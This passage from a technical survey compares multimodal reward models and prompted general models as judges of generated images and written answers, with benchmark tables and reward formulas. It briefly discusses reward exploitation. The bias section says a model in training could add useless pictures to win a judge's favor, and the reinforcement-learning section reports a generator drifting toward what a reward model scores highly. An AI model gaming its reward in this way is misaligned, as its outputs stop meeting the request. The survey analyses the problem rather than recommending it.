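| Average of the eight | 85.4 | 78.4 | 85.3 | 77.2 |
| ImageReward test set | 55.3 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 60.0 |

CrossPairs restored average visual understanding to the untrained model's level without reducing preference accuracy. Counting accuracy ended up well above its original level, which made up for lower scores than the untrained model's on Winoground and CVBench's relation test. CrossPairs even lowered accuracy on the relation test by 4.4 points. With SmolVLM2, CrossPairs recovered 4.2 of the 6.7 points lost.

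These tests closely resemble the CrossPairs, so improvement on them is not surprising. MJ-Bench is a harder test because it uses ordinary pairs of generated pictures, with human labels for which one fits the prompt better. CrossPairs raised accuracy there from 62.4% to 68.0%. The gains were largest on counting and position, but accuracy on actions also rose, by 6.9 points, even though none of the altered captions involved actions.

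Much of the benefit comes from the content of the data rather than its form. Training on the same five datasets as ordinary question answering brought visual understanding to 82.2%, which is more than half of the recovery. Because this training uses the model's text output and never trains the scoring layer, its success suggests that the problem lies partly in damage that preference training does to the network, not only in the scoring layer.

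Training a model to reject wrong captions can also make it give lower scores to correct captions that are worded differently. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) reports this effect in CLIP. After such training, CLIP scored a photo of brown grass lower with "chestnut grass" than with "blue grass". Adding correct paraphrases to the training data fixed this. CrossPairs contain no such paraphrases, and none of the eight tests would reveal the problem.

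### Effects on generated pictures

Su and colleagues then used their reward model to improve image generators and measured the results with GenEval, a set of 553 prompts that specify objects, colors, counts and positions. In best-of-n selection, where the reward model picks one of several images, they report an average gain of 4.0% over other reward models.

That is roughly the lead over the average of seven other judges. With 50 pictures to choose from, the lead over the best of them was smaller, at about two points, or about a dozen prompts. For the generator SD-Turbo, the new model reached 64.5%, HPSv3 62.4% and UnifiedReward 62.0%. For FLUX.1-Schnell, the new model reached 78.1%, and plain CLIP was second with 75.7%.

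CrossPairs made only a small difference to selection but mattered much more in reinforcement learning, where the paper reports an average gain of 5.5%. After 50 rounds of training with the full reward model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 61.5% on GenEval. When the reward model was trained on preferences alone, the generator's score fell from about 46% in round 10 to about 39% in round 50. CrossPairs likely matter more in reinforcement learning because selection can only choose among images the generator already makes, while reinforcement learning keeps pushing the generator toward whatever the reward model scores highly. For example, a generator trained with HPSv3 produced a photorealistic portrait on a black background when prompted for a flat vector logo on a white one.

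The starting point was artificially low because the researchers ran the generator with settings that produce poor pictures. GenEval's automatic scoring, which relies on an object detector and CLIP, has also become less reliable. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared it with human judgment and found an error of 2.4 points for a generator from 2022 but 17.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It often marked Gemini's pictures wrong when people found them correct. An error that affected every judge's pictures equally would not change the judges' ranking, but a two-point lead could depend on which correct pictures the detector rejects. Scoring error is a much weaker explanation for the drop from 46% to 39% without CrossPairs and the rise to 61.5% with them.

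### Where UnifiedReward falls

UnifiedReward scores 77.2% on visual understanding and 60.0% on preferences. It does about as well as HPSv3 on visual understanding but predicts preferences less accurately, and it trails the CrossPairs model on both. Even the Qwen3-2B model trained on preferences alone does slightly better on visual understanding, although UnifiedReward's training included 101,000 examples of judging written answers. UnifiedReward's best result is on Winoground, where it beats the CrossPairs model, and its worst results are on position and counting.

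This comparison is somewhat unfair to UnifiedReward. Su and colleagues had every model score one picture with one caption at a time. In that setting, UnifiedReward can give only whole-number ratings, so it cannot show a slight preference between two captions that both earn a 4. UnifiedReward also started from an older VLM, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which Su and colleagues did not test. Without that model's score, it is impossible to tell whether joint training weakened, preserved or improved UnifiedReward's visual understanding.

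### What this implies for joint training

Choosing between two short captions is related to judging written answers but is a different task. A judge that can't tell left from right will miss some false statements in an answer about a photo, but even one that can may fail to follow a calculation or may prefer a long answer to a correct one. Su and colleagues found damage to a skill that judges of written answers need, but they did not test their models on VL-RewardBench or any similar benchmark, so they did not measure how much worse those judgments become.

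Their explanation suggests one way a joint mix could help, although this is an inference they did not test. Preference data for understanding tasks already have the form of CrossPairs. Two answers to the question about the kayaker's attire share the same photo, so the model can't choose between them by the photo's appeal and has to compare the text with the picture. Adding such pairs to preferences between generated images might protect visual understanding as CrossPairs do. The protection would probably be weaker, because written answers also differ in length and style, which the model could use as shortcuts, while the captions in a CrossPair differ by only a word or two.

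Adding written answers did not make Omni-Reward's model better at judging generated images. That result may not count against this idea, because CrossPairs did not raise accuracy on ImageReward's test set either, and helped only on tests of whether a picture matched its prompt. Running the caption tests on Omni-Reward's generation specialist and its joint model would show whether written answers have the same benefit.

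## Multimodal RewardBench 2: general models against trained reward models

Preference training can weaken a VLM's visual understanding, so a developer might do better to skip it and prompt a strong general model as the judge. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) compares general models with trained reward models on both generation and understanding. The team at Meta released the benchmark in December 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026. The best general models outscored every trained reward model they tested, including UnifiedReward.

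### Four tasks and 4,000 pairs

The benchmark has 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: text-to-image generation, image editing, interleaved generation, and multimodal reasoning. Some of the edits combine two or three input pictures. In interleaved generation, the output mixes text with pictures, as in an illustrated story or a how-to guide. In multimodal reasoning, a model solves a visual problem and may crop or draw pictures along the way. The first Multimodal RewardBench, from Yasunaga and colleagues, has only written answers.

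The outputs come from 23 models and agents, including GPT-Image-1, Imagen 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, which are much stronger than the generators used for GenAI-Bench or HPDv2. The differences between outputs can be small, because 57.4% of the pairs contain two outputs from the same model. In one pair, both pictures come from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, and one loses because it shows the wrong number of people. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses the text-to-image prompts to test generators and describes them as generally simpler than those of real users.

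For the three generation tasks, the researchers wanted pairs that were hard for AI judges but clear to people. Nine general models, from Gemma-3 4B to GPT-5, compared each pair in both orders. If at least 17 of the 18 verdicts agreed, the researchers dropped the pair as too easy. This filter is milder than VL-RewardBench's, which kept only pairs that four models all got wrong. It also removed some pairs that nearly all the models got wrong. In a check on about 400 pairs, the models' consensus contradicted the human choice on about a tenth of the dropped pairs.

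Three professional annotators then compared the outputs in each remaining pair. The researchers dropped pairs with strong disagreement or no clear preference, which left 3,000 of about 5,900. On those, the annotators agreed 95.6% of the time, excluding ties. This selection makes agreement higher than it would be on ordinary pairs, but it also means that a judge's errors here are mostly real errors rather than differences in taste.

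For reasoning, annotators checked each answer separately. The preferred answer in every pair is correct, and all three annotators found its reasoning free of major errors. The rejected answer is wrong in 676 pairs. In the other 324 it is correct, but all three annotators found major errors in its reasoning, so a judge that checks only final answers can't tell the two apart.

### Scores of the general models

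Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and each verdict counts separately. If a judge is right in both orders on a share $c$ of the pairs and changes its choice with the order on a share $f$, its accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = c + \frac{f}{2}$$

A judge that always picks the first output therefore scores 50%. The table gives accuracy in percent for some of the general models. With 1,000 pairs per task, a gap of two or three points on one task can be due to chance.

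| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Interleaved | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 58.3 | 60.2 | 61.1 | 49.4 | 57.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.1 | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.9 |

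Gemini 3 Pro leads on every task. It might have had a slight advantage because the researchers used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the filtering, but not Gemini 3 Pro. However, its lead is largest on reasoning, where they didn't use the filter.

GPT-4o's scores are also a problem for the trained reward models, because several of them, including UnifiedReward-Think, learned partly from its output. GPT-4o is close to chance at judging reasoning on this benchmark.

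General models that judge pictures well also tend to judge reasoning well. Across the 15 general models that Hu and colleagues list, the correlation between text-to-image and reasoning scores works out to about 0.9. On the Omni-RewardBench of Jin and colleagues, whose judges included specialists such as PickScore, the closest equivalent correlation was only 0.33. (A 2026 ACL benchmark by Chan and colleagues is a different test with the same name.) Correlations like these are weak evidence about transfer.

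### Scores of the trained reward models

None of the trained reward models could judge all four tasks. UnifiedReward judged text-to-image pairs and written reasoning but not editing. Hu and colleagues knew of no reward model made for interleaved outputs. To keep the comparison fair, they tested editing only on pairs with one input picture, and reasoning only on answers without pictures.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing, one input picture | Reasoning, text-only answers |
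|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 74.3 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 66.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.4 | 57.8 | 53.7 |
| UnifiedReward | 59.8 | | 55.1 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | | |
| EditReward | | 67.2 | |
| PickScore | 58.6 | | |
| VQAScore (no preference training) | 58.3 | | |
| HPSv2 | 54.7 | | |
| ImageReward | 54.0 | | |

EditReward, which specializes in editing, is the only trained reward model here that keeps up with Qwen3-VL-32B. UnifiedReward trails Qwen3-VL-32B by 4.3 points on images and 14.8 on reasoning. But it scores slightly higher on images than Gemma-3 27B, which beat it on Omni-RewardBench, so general models aren't always better judges than trained reward models.

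The UnifiedReward version tested here starts from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is also in the table. Reward training seems to have added 9.4 points on text-to-image and 1.4 on reasoning. The reasoning gain is negligible. At most 350 pairs have two text-only answers, so 1.4 points is five pairs or fewer.

Most of UnifiedReward's apparent 9.4-point gain could come from getting a usable score out of its base model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, rather than from preference training. The base model performs at chance when it has to write out a comparison of two pictures. VQAScore uses the same model without any preference training and reaches 58.3% when it scores pictures by the probability of "yes", as Su and colleagues did with their untrained models.

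### Older training pictures

Hu and colleagues suggest that the trained models do poorly because they were trained on images from older generators. HPSv3's results support this. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), it scores 76.9% on the test set of HPDv3, its own dataset, compared with 72.4% for GPT-5. On Multimodal RewardBench 2, HPSv3 falls to 60.2%, while GPT-5 scores 70.5%.

In *MJ-Bench*, an older benchmark, Chen et al. also found that small scoring models gave better feedback than open VLMs on image quality and match with the prompt, though GPT-4o was the best judge of generated pictures on average. On the newer pictures in Multimodal RewardBench 2, Qwen3-VL-32B beats all the scoring models.

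The best evidence comes from Kan and colleagues, who tested recent versions of UnifiedReward and UnifiedReward-Think alongside Qwen3.5-9B, the general model both start from. All three judged the same text-to-image pairs.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench-Verified | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3 | 70.7 | 66.3 |
| UnifiedReward | 69.2 | 72.8 | 57.9 |
| UnifiedReward-Think | 72.8 | 81.7 | 65.5 |

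On the older pictures in GenAI-Bench, both reward models beat their base model. On newer pictures from stronger generators, UnifiedReward scores 8.4 points below the base model, and UnifiedReward-Think is about level with it. The comparison with UnifiedReward-Think is fairer because the base model also reasoned before its verdict. So the reward training helped with the kind of picture in GenAI-Bench but had no measurable benefit for the newer ones.

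Kan and colleagues' reward model starts from the same base but reaches 72.0%, after training that included pictures from newer generators. A reward model for images may need new training data every time generators improve, and a developer can avoid that recurring work by prompting a general model.

### General models released in 2026

Later papers report text-to-image and editing scores for newer general models.

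| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.1 | 77.4 | *Auto-Rubric as Reward* |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with a written rubric | 78.9 | 79.2 | *Auto-Rubric as Reward* |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.7 | 73.7 | Kan and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.8 | 71.7 | Kan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5 | 68.5 | Kan and colleagues |

Kan and colleagues also list Gemini 3.1 Pro, with exactly the scores the original paper gives for Gemini 3 Pro, so they probably copied them from there.

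Small differences between papers mean little, because the prompt affects the score. For Qwen3-VL-8B on text-to-image, Hu and colleagues report 59.4%, Kan and colleagues report 61.2%, and *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports 57.6%. The gap is much larger for Qwen3.5-9B on editing, where Kan and colleagues report 64.4% and *Think Before You Score* (2026) reports 51.4%. GPT-5.4's apparent decline from GPT-5 could easily have the same cause.

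The rubric in the table lets a developer use preference data without training the judge. A VLM explains why people preferred one output in each labeled pair. A second step keeps only the explanations that lead back to the right choice, and a language model merges these into one set of criteria, which goes into the judge's prompt. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports that this also raised GPT-5's scores, by 4.2 points on text-to-image and 3.7 on editing.

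*Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) tested 21 reward models on a second editing benchmark, which has 2,251 pairs. It reports that general multimodal models showed promise as judges and improved consistently when they reasoned before judging.

### Biases of the general models

General models are worse at comparing two outputs of the same model than outputs of different models. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro scores 79.7% when the images come from different generators and 70.4% when they come from the same one. Qwen3-VL-32B scores 71.0% and 59.1%. The same-model scores are the relevant ones for training, since best-of-n selection and GRPO both compare outputs of a single model.

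In the reasoning task, judges favor answers that contain pictures. When one answer has a picture and the other is only text, GPT-5 is right 88.2% of the time if the answer with the picture is better, but 38.9% of the time if the text-only answer is better. Gemini 3 Pro has a smaller bias, with a gap of 16 to 18 points depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. A model in training could exploit this bias by adding pictures that contribute nothing to its reasoning.

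The order of the outputs also affects prompted judges. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports gaps of 30 to 35 points between the two orders, which human-guided rubrics cut to about 10. Repeating the question helps less. When Hu and colleagues took the majority of nine verdicts, GPT and Gemini models gained about one point and Qwen3-VL models gained nothing.

### Benchmark scores and best-of-n results

To check whether a judge's benchmark score predicts its usefulness, Hu and colleagues had seven general models choose the best of eight outputs in knockout tournaments. Each set of outputs came from one model, and they tested a stronger and a weaker model on each of the four tasks. With GPT-5 choosing, the image generator FLUX improved from 73% to 79% on the GenAI-Bench prompts (not the vote-based test of the same name), and GPT-4o improved from 32% to 45% on EMMA, a test of visual reasoning. In all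 eight settings, a judge's benchmark score correlated above 0.8 with the quality of the outputs it chose.

With only seven judges, a single correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.97, although eight similar results are much more convincing than one. All seven were general models, so the experiment doesn't show whether the link holds for trained reward models.

*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* reports that, for its own reward models, benchmark rank did not predict best-of-n rank. Retraining one of them on a model's own mistakes led it to select captions with fewer false objects but lowered its score on every reward benchmark. Benchmark scores may separate weak judges from strong ones without reliably ranking judges of similar accuracy.

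### What a trained judge can still offer

A prompted general model can already judge both generation and understanding, as well as interleaved outputs and editing. A trained unified model is therefore worth using only if it is more accurate, cheaper or more open.

In published scores, general models are more accurate than trained reward models, at least on pictures from recent generators. A better argument for trained reward models is that they can save compute. A general judge usually writes out a comparison for every pair. Scoring each output separately takes less compute but is less accurate. In *Think Before You Score*, Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on text-to-image pairs drops from 64.5% to 59.4% when it scores pictures one at a time. Reward training raised accuracy with separate scoring to 67.9%, so training can be worthwhile where a developer needs a separate score for each output.

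The main reward model in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* is a single linear layer on top of a frozen Qwen3-VL-32B. It learned to score a web caption above a copy with one fact changed, such as a red fence made blue, using about a thousandth of the computation of full fine-tuning. It averages 59.9% over the four tasks, level with GPT-4o but 4.7 points below the same Qwen model prompted as a judge. It takes less computation to run than the prompted judge because it generates no text and reads each output only once. It also matches GPT-4o on editing despite training only on captions, so some of what it learned about text carried over to generated images.

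Open models are useful to developers who can't send their data to an outside company, or who need a judge that stays the same throughout a long project. These developers no longer need a trained reward model. Qwen3.5-397B is openly available and scores about as well as GPT-5 on text-to-image and editing, though with 397 billion parameters it needs far more hardware than a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

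## UnifiedReward-Flex, RubricRM and TRM: unifying only within visual generation

Three reward models from 2026 judge generated images but not written answers. UnifiedReward's developers introduced UnifiedReward-Flex, which also judges videos, in *Unified Personalized Reward Model for Vision Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2026). RubricRM, from Kan and colleagues, and the Thinking Reward Model (TRM), from *Think Before You Score*, judge generated and edited images. All three models write their own criteria for each case, whereas in Omni-RewardBench a person writes the criterion for each comparison.

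None of the three papers reports a failed attempt to judge written answers as well. Wang and colleagues object to fixed criteria but give no reason for leaving out understanding tasks. Kan and colleagues list video as something RubricRM can't judge, but don't discuss extending it to written answers. TRM's developers chose generation and editing as two representative tasks that share the goal of estimating how well an output meets a request. That goal applies equally well to judging an answer about a photo, so it doesn't explain why TRM covers only generation and editing.

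UnifiedReward-Flex starts from UnifiedReward-Think, which can judge written answers. Wang and colleagues then trained it only on images and videos, and they don't report testing whether it can still judge written answers.

### UnifiedReward-Flex: criteria that change with the prompt

UnifiedReward-Think scores every pair of images on the same three criteria. UnifiedReward-Flex keeps three fixed headings (semantic alignment, visual quality and aesthetics) but writes new criteria under each one to suit the prompt and the two images. It can also add a heading. For the prompt "a child healing a wounded kirin" (a mythical creature), it added "Narrative & Interaction" to judge whether the picture showed a believable healing scene. The model picks a winner under each heading and then an overall winner.

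In the published examples, the two outputs split ten points between them on each criterion. One prompt asks for a woman on the left of the frame with a blurred café behind her. The picture with the woman on the left gets 9 points for composition and the other gets 1. Neither picture clearly shows a café, so each gets 5 for the background. A score of 5 can therefore mean that both pictures failed, and the scores are useful only for comparing the two.

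Flexible criteria can also count the same strength twice. In another example, a person pours water from a kettle and the prompt asks for a still camera. The camera moves in Video 1, which loses that criterion by 1 to 9. Video 1 still wins on semantic alignment, partly because it scores 9 to 1 on realistic pouring. Without that criterion, Video 2 would lead by 16 to 14. Video 1 then gets another 10 to 0 for its water under realism.

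UnifiedReward-Flex first learned to reproduce 90,000 judgments by GPT-5.2, half about images and half about videos. Wang and colleagues then used DPO on the remaining 10,000 or so pairs. The model wrote two judgments of each pair, and if both had the correct verdict, GPT-5.2 chose the one with better reasoning. UnifiedReward-Think's rewards had no such check on reasoning. Including the pairs for which both verdicts were correct seems to have raised accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points on four tests. Any one of these gains could be chance, but accuracy rose on all four.

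On the text-to-image part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, UnifiedReward-Flex scores 69.2%, compared with 66.0% for UnifiedReward-Think and 60.0% for UnifiedReward. On GenAI-Bench videos, the three score 82.5%, 80.3% and 76.8%. Wang and colleagues credit the adaptive criteria for the lead over UnifiedReward-Think, but they also changed the preference data and added GPT-5.2's judgments and DPO. The image pairs come from HPSv3's dataset, whose newer pictures could help on Multimodal RewardBench 2 regardless of the criteria. Before DPO, UnifiedReward-Flex scored lower than UnifiedReward-Think on three of the four tests. The paper doesn't include a model trained on the same data with fixed criteria, which would show how much the flexibility contributes.

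The order of the two outputs also affected the verdicts. According to the model card for *UnifiedReward Flex qwen3vl 4b*, the developers released new weights in May 2026 to reduce this bias. The paper's tests shuffled the order, which keeps the bias from favoring one side overall but doesn't make individual verdicts more reliable.

### RubricRM: an editing request from criteria to verdict

RubricRM also compares two images, but it gives each criterion an explicit weight. It writes three to five criteria, describes what each score from 0 to 4 means, and scores both images. The total for image $k$ is

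$$S_k = \sum_i w_i s_{i,k}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of criterion $i$ and $s_{i,k}$ is the image's score on it. The weights add up to 1, and the image with the higher total wins.

In one of Kan and colleagues' examples, the request is to turn a picture of a toy airplane into a kindergarten poster with a title at the top, a fun fact on the left, a safety message on the right and a question in bold at the bottom. RubricRM receives the original picture, the request and two finished posters. It gives 40% of the weight to the accuracy and placement of the text, 30% to the kindergarten style and 30% to preserving the airplane.

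Poster A gets 4 on every criterion. Poster B gets 4 for text, 3 for style because it looks more generic, and 2 for preservation because it has incorrect labels reading "Black" that point to the propeller and wings. The totals are

$$S_A = 0.4(4) + 0.3(4) + 0.3(4) = 4.0$$

$$S_B = 0.4(4) + 0.3(3) + 0.3(2) = 3.1$$

so RubricRM chooses A. A person can see exactly where B lost points, and can also see weaknesses in the rubric. B gets full marks for text despite its false labels, because that criterion covers only the text in the request. The criterion also combines accuracy with placement, although RubricRM's instructions tell it to check one thing at a time.

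To make training examples, the researchers gave Gemini 3.1 Pro each pair and the human preference, and had it write a rubric and scores. They dropped examples whose total scores contradicted the preference. This keeps wrong verdicts out of the training data, but Gemini can still choose criteria to fit the known winner.

After learning from these examples, RubricRM went through GRPO with a reward for each criterion. During this stage it scored the images using Gemini's rubric, so GRPO trained it to apply criteria rather than to write them. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference between the two images' scores on criterion $i$, the reward is

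$$R = \sum_i w_i \phi_i \left(1 - \frac{|\Delta_i^{\text{model}} - \Delta_i^{\text{Gemini}}|}{8}\right)$$

The factor $\phi_i$ is 1 if RubricRM and Gemini pick the same image on that criterion or both rate it a tie. It is 0.6 if only one of them rates it a tie and 0.1 if they pick different images.

For the prompt "writer creates stories, Overhead shot", RubricRM chose the correct image but disagreed with Gemini about which image showed the theme better. Gemini scored the images 4 and 2 on that criterion, and RubricRM scored them 2 and 3. The differences are +2 and −1, so the term in parentheses is 0.625 and $\phi_i$ reduces it to 0.0625. The total reward is 0.63 out of 1. UnifiedReward-Think's accuracy reward would have given this response the maximum. But people labeled only the overall preference, so RubricRM's reward on each criterion measures agreement with Gemini.

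Kan and colleagues also trained versions on the same pairs with only the preference labels. On text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, the 9-billion-parameter model scored 70.3% when trained with rubrics and 66.4% with labels alone. For editing, the figures were 73.8% and 69.2%. This is better evidence than the comparison between UnifiedReward-Flex and UnifiedReward-Think, though it doesn't separate the benefit of adaptive criteria from the benefit of reasoning in writing. The smaller model did slightly better with labels alone on one of the three editing tests.

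RubricRM's criteria depend on the prompt. When it wrote several rubrics for the same text-to-image prompt, the criteria had an average similarity of 0.763, compared with 0.597 across different prompts of the same type and 0.563 across different types. Criteria that Gemini and a GPT model wrote for the same comparisons overlapped by only 45% on average, so a different teacher might have produced a judge with noticeably different priorities.

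### TRM: yes-or-no checks before a score

TRM scores one image at a time. It writes a list of checks, answers yes or no to each, summarizes the answers under three headings, and gives a score from 0 to 10. Two of the headings, prompt alignment and visual quality, apply to both generation and editing. The third is aesthetics for generated images and consistency with the original for edits.

For the airplane poster, TRM would receive the original picture, the request and one poster. It might check that the title is at the top and that the airplane looks unchanged, and the stray labels could fail a check on consistency. If the edit left the original picture unchanged, the instructions would require a score of 0. TRM has no explicit weights, and serious defects that the checks missed can still lower the score. Unlike with RubricRM, a person can't recalculate the final score from the answers to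 the checks.

TRM scores images individually partly because smaller models are inconsistent when they compare two images. When the order of edited images in Multimodal RewardBench 2 was reversed, Qwen3.5-9B changed its choice on 54.7% of pairs. Its accuracy averaged 51.4% over the two orders, so it was right both times on only about 24% of pairs. Scoring images separately also avoids comparing every pair in a large group.

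TRM first learned from about 20,000 generation examples and 28,000 editing examples. A teacher model wrote the checks, answers and scores for these examples, and human experts reviewed and corrected them. TRM then learned from about 4,000 preference pairs through reinforcement learning.

The developers first tried a reward based on the Bradley-Terry model, but it pushed scores toward the extremes. That reward keeps growing as the gap between two images widens, even after the model has ranked them correctly. Their replacement, Pairwise Dual-Group Relative Policy Optimization (PD-GRPO), stops rewarding the gap once it is large enough. TRM evaluates each image eight times without seeing the other one. If $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ are the average scores of the preferred and rejected images, an evaluation with score $s$ earns 1 point when

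$$s - \mu^- > m \quad \text{(preferred image)}, \qquad \mu^+ - s > m \quad \text{(rejected image)}$$

and otherwise earns nothing, apart from a small reward for correct formatting. The margin $m$ is 0.05 for generation and 0 for editing, on normalized scores. If the rejected picture averages 0.60, a score of 0.70 for the preferred picture earns the point and 0.63 doesn't. A score of 0.95 earns no more than 0.70, so the model has no reason to exaggerate.

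### Scores on Multimodal RewardBench 2

The table gives accuracy in percent. The first of TRM's two text-to-image results excludes pairs it scored equally, and the second gives half credit for them. The other judges compare the two images in each pair directly.

| Judge | Text-to-image | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward, 9B | 57.9 | |
| UnifiedReward-Think, 9B | 65.5 | |
| UnifiedReward-Flex, 8B | 69.2 | |
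| RubricRM, 4B | 70.5 | 73.2 |
| RubricRM, 9B | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| TRM, 9B | 67.9 / 63.9 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reward training | 66.3 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B, no reward training | 72.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.4, no reward training | 67.5 | 68.5 |

RubricRM performs about as well as Qwen3.5-397B, a general model over 40 times its size. This strengthens the case for trained reward models, at least for developers who can't run such a large judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro is still ahead on both tasks, based on its scores in *Auto-Rubric as Reward*. On GenAI-Bench-Verified, the cleaned set of public votes, RubricRM and UnifiedReward-Flex are nearly tied at 84.5% and 84.2%.

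TRM's 67.9% is too favorable in this comparison because it excludes the 20.7% of pairs to which TRM gave equal scores, while the other judges have to choose a winner for every pair. With half credit for ties, TRM scores 63.9%, slightly below its base model when that model compares pairs directly. When the base model scores images separately, it gives equal scores to 56.6% of the pairs and gets 53.5% with half credit.

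TRM's 58.2% for editing probably counts ties as errors, since the untrained base model gets only 30.9%, far below chance, when it scores edits separately. If TRM's scores tied as often for edits as for generated images, half credit for ties would raise its result to about 69%.

### Separate or shared training for generation and editing

Kan and colleagues trained separate versions of RubricRM for generation and editing and released them as SkyJM. The model card for *SkyJM Gen 9B* lists two sizes of each. The researchers don't explain why they kept the weights separate, but Gemini's rubrics suggest that the tasks need different criteria. For edits, 21% of the criteria are about preserving the original, which doesn't apply to generation. For generated images, visual quality is the most common criterion, at 18%.

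TRM's developers accept that generation and editing need different criteria, but argue that the same process can produce and apply them. They first trained one model on supervised examples of both tasks. They then used reinforcement learning with different learning rates and penalties for each task, but *Think Before You Score* doesn't state whether this produced one final model or two. The two tasks may therefore share weights only through the supervised stage.

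Neither paper compares joint training with separate training. RubricRM's higher scores don't show which works better, because although both models start from Qwen3.5-9B, they learned from different examples and judge images in different ways. The papers' tests also differ. On EditScore-ERB, an editing benchmark both papers use, Qwen3.5-9B without further training scores 79.5% for following instructions in Kan and colleagues' paper and 61.2% in the TRM paper. A direct test would be to train one RubricRM model on all 62,530 of its image pairs and compare it with the two existing versions.

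### Training image and video models

In the TRM paper, TRM served as the reward for three image generators and five image editors, and nearly every reported score improved. The table shows some of the results. TIIF measures how well images follow detailed instructions, and ImgEdit measures editing quality.

| Model trained with TRM | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | TIIF, long prompts | 75.62 | 81.43 |
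| FLUX.1-dev | TIIF, long prompts | 74.82 | 81.38 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | TIIF, long prompts | 72.81 | 76.15 |
| BAGEL | ImgEdit | 3.37 | 3.91 |
| FLUX.2-Klein-9B | ImgEdit | 4.05 | 4.13 |
| SenseNova-U1.5 | ImgEdit | 4.30 | 4.52 |

TRM worked as well for training SenseNova-U1.5 as EditScore, a specialist editing judge with 72 billion parameters. The model scored 4.52 on ImgEdit when trained with TRM and 4.51 with EditScore, and the two results were within 0.03 points on a second benchmark in English and Chinese. After 300 training steps, the spread of rewards within each group had shrunk by 14.9% with TRM and 50.5% with EditScore. A wider spread should give GRPO more to learn from, but here it didn't lead to clearly better edits.

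The developers didn't compare TRM with UnifiedReward or the untrained Qwen3.5-9B as a reward, so the results show that TRM can improve image models, but not how much of the improvement depends on its reward training.

UnifiedReward-Flex only picks the winner of each pair, so Wang and colleagues had to turn its choices into numbers for GRPO. They generated nine images for each prompt and compared every pair. An image that beats six of the other eight has a win rate of 0.75. They calculated one win rate from the overall verdicts and another from the three fixed headings, converted both to advantages, and combined them with 70% of the weight on the headings.

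Training with UnifiedReward-Flex raised FLUX.1-dev's score from 59.4% to 74.0% on UniGenBench, which tests how well images match their prompts. UnifiedReward-Think raised it to 68.9% and UnifiedReward to 60.9%, while HPSv2, HPSv3 and PickScore slightly lowered it. The training prompts came from the same benchmark family, so GenEval, an outside test, is more informative. There, the score rose from 62.2% to 69.6% with UnifiedReward-Flex and to 68.2% with UnifiedReward-Think, a gap of 1.4 points between the two rewards, compared with 5.1 on UniGenBench. Despite its lower accuracy on pairs, TRM raised the same generator's GenEval score by a similar amount, from 66% to 73%, under different settings.

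UnifiedReward-Flex helped less with stronger generators. The newer FLUX.2-klein gained 2.6 points on UniGenBench. In video, training Wan2.1 with UnifiedReward-Flex raised its score for the amount of motion from 58.6 to 70.8, whereas training with VideoReward cut it to 41.6. With the newer Wan2.2, UnifiedReward-Flex raised the score only from 80.0 to 80.5.

Adaptive reasoning added little to the total training time. On 32 GPUs, each FLUX.1-dev training step took 143 seconds with UnifiedReward-Flex, 124 with UnifiedReward-Think and 102 with PickScore. Kan and colleagues did not train an image model with RubricRM, so its usefulness as a reward is untested.

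## Training other models on a unified reward

Developers care about a reward model's accuracy mainly because they use its judgments to train other models. UnifiedReward's developers used theirs to train VLMs to write better answers and generators to make better pictures and videos. Most scores rose, but it is less clear whether they rose because a single reward model had learned to judge both kinds of output. Only one of the experiments addresses this directly.

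### From ten outputs to one preference pair

Wang and colleagues have the model in training produce ten outputs for the same prompt or question, then split them into five pairs. UnifiedReward picks the better output in each pair, which gives a list of five winners, $C$, and a list of five losers, $R$. It then rates all ten outputs one at a time. If $S(O)$ is the rating of output $O$, the final preference pair is

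$$O_{\text{preferred}} = \arg\max_{O \in C} S(O), \qquad O_{\text{rejected}} = \arg\min_{O \in R} S(O)$$

The developers keep the highest-rated winner and the lowest-rated loser, discard the other eight outputs, and train the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. They built about 14,000 pairs for each model, or 10,000 for video generation.

The procedure takes 15 verdicts per prompt, while comparing every output with every other would take 45. The two final outputs usually come from different pairs, so UnifiedReward may never have compared them with each other.

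Pairing the ten outputs can help only when UnifiedReward's comparisons disagree with its ratings or when several outputs get the same rating, which is common on a scale of 1 to 5. Otherwise, the highest-rated output would always win its pair and the lowest-rated would always lose, so the ratings alone would be enough.

### Better answers, mostly on tests graded by AI

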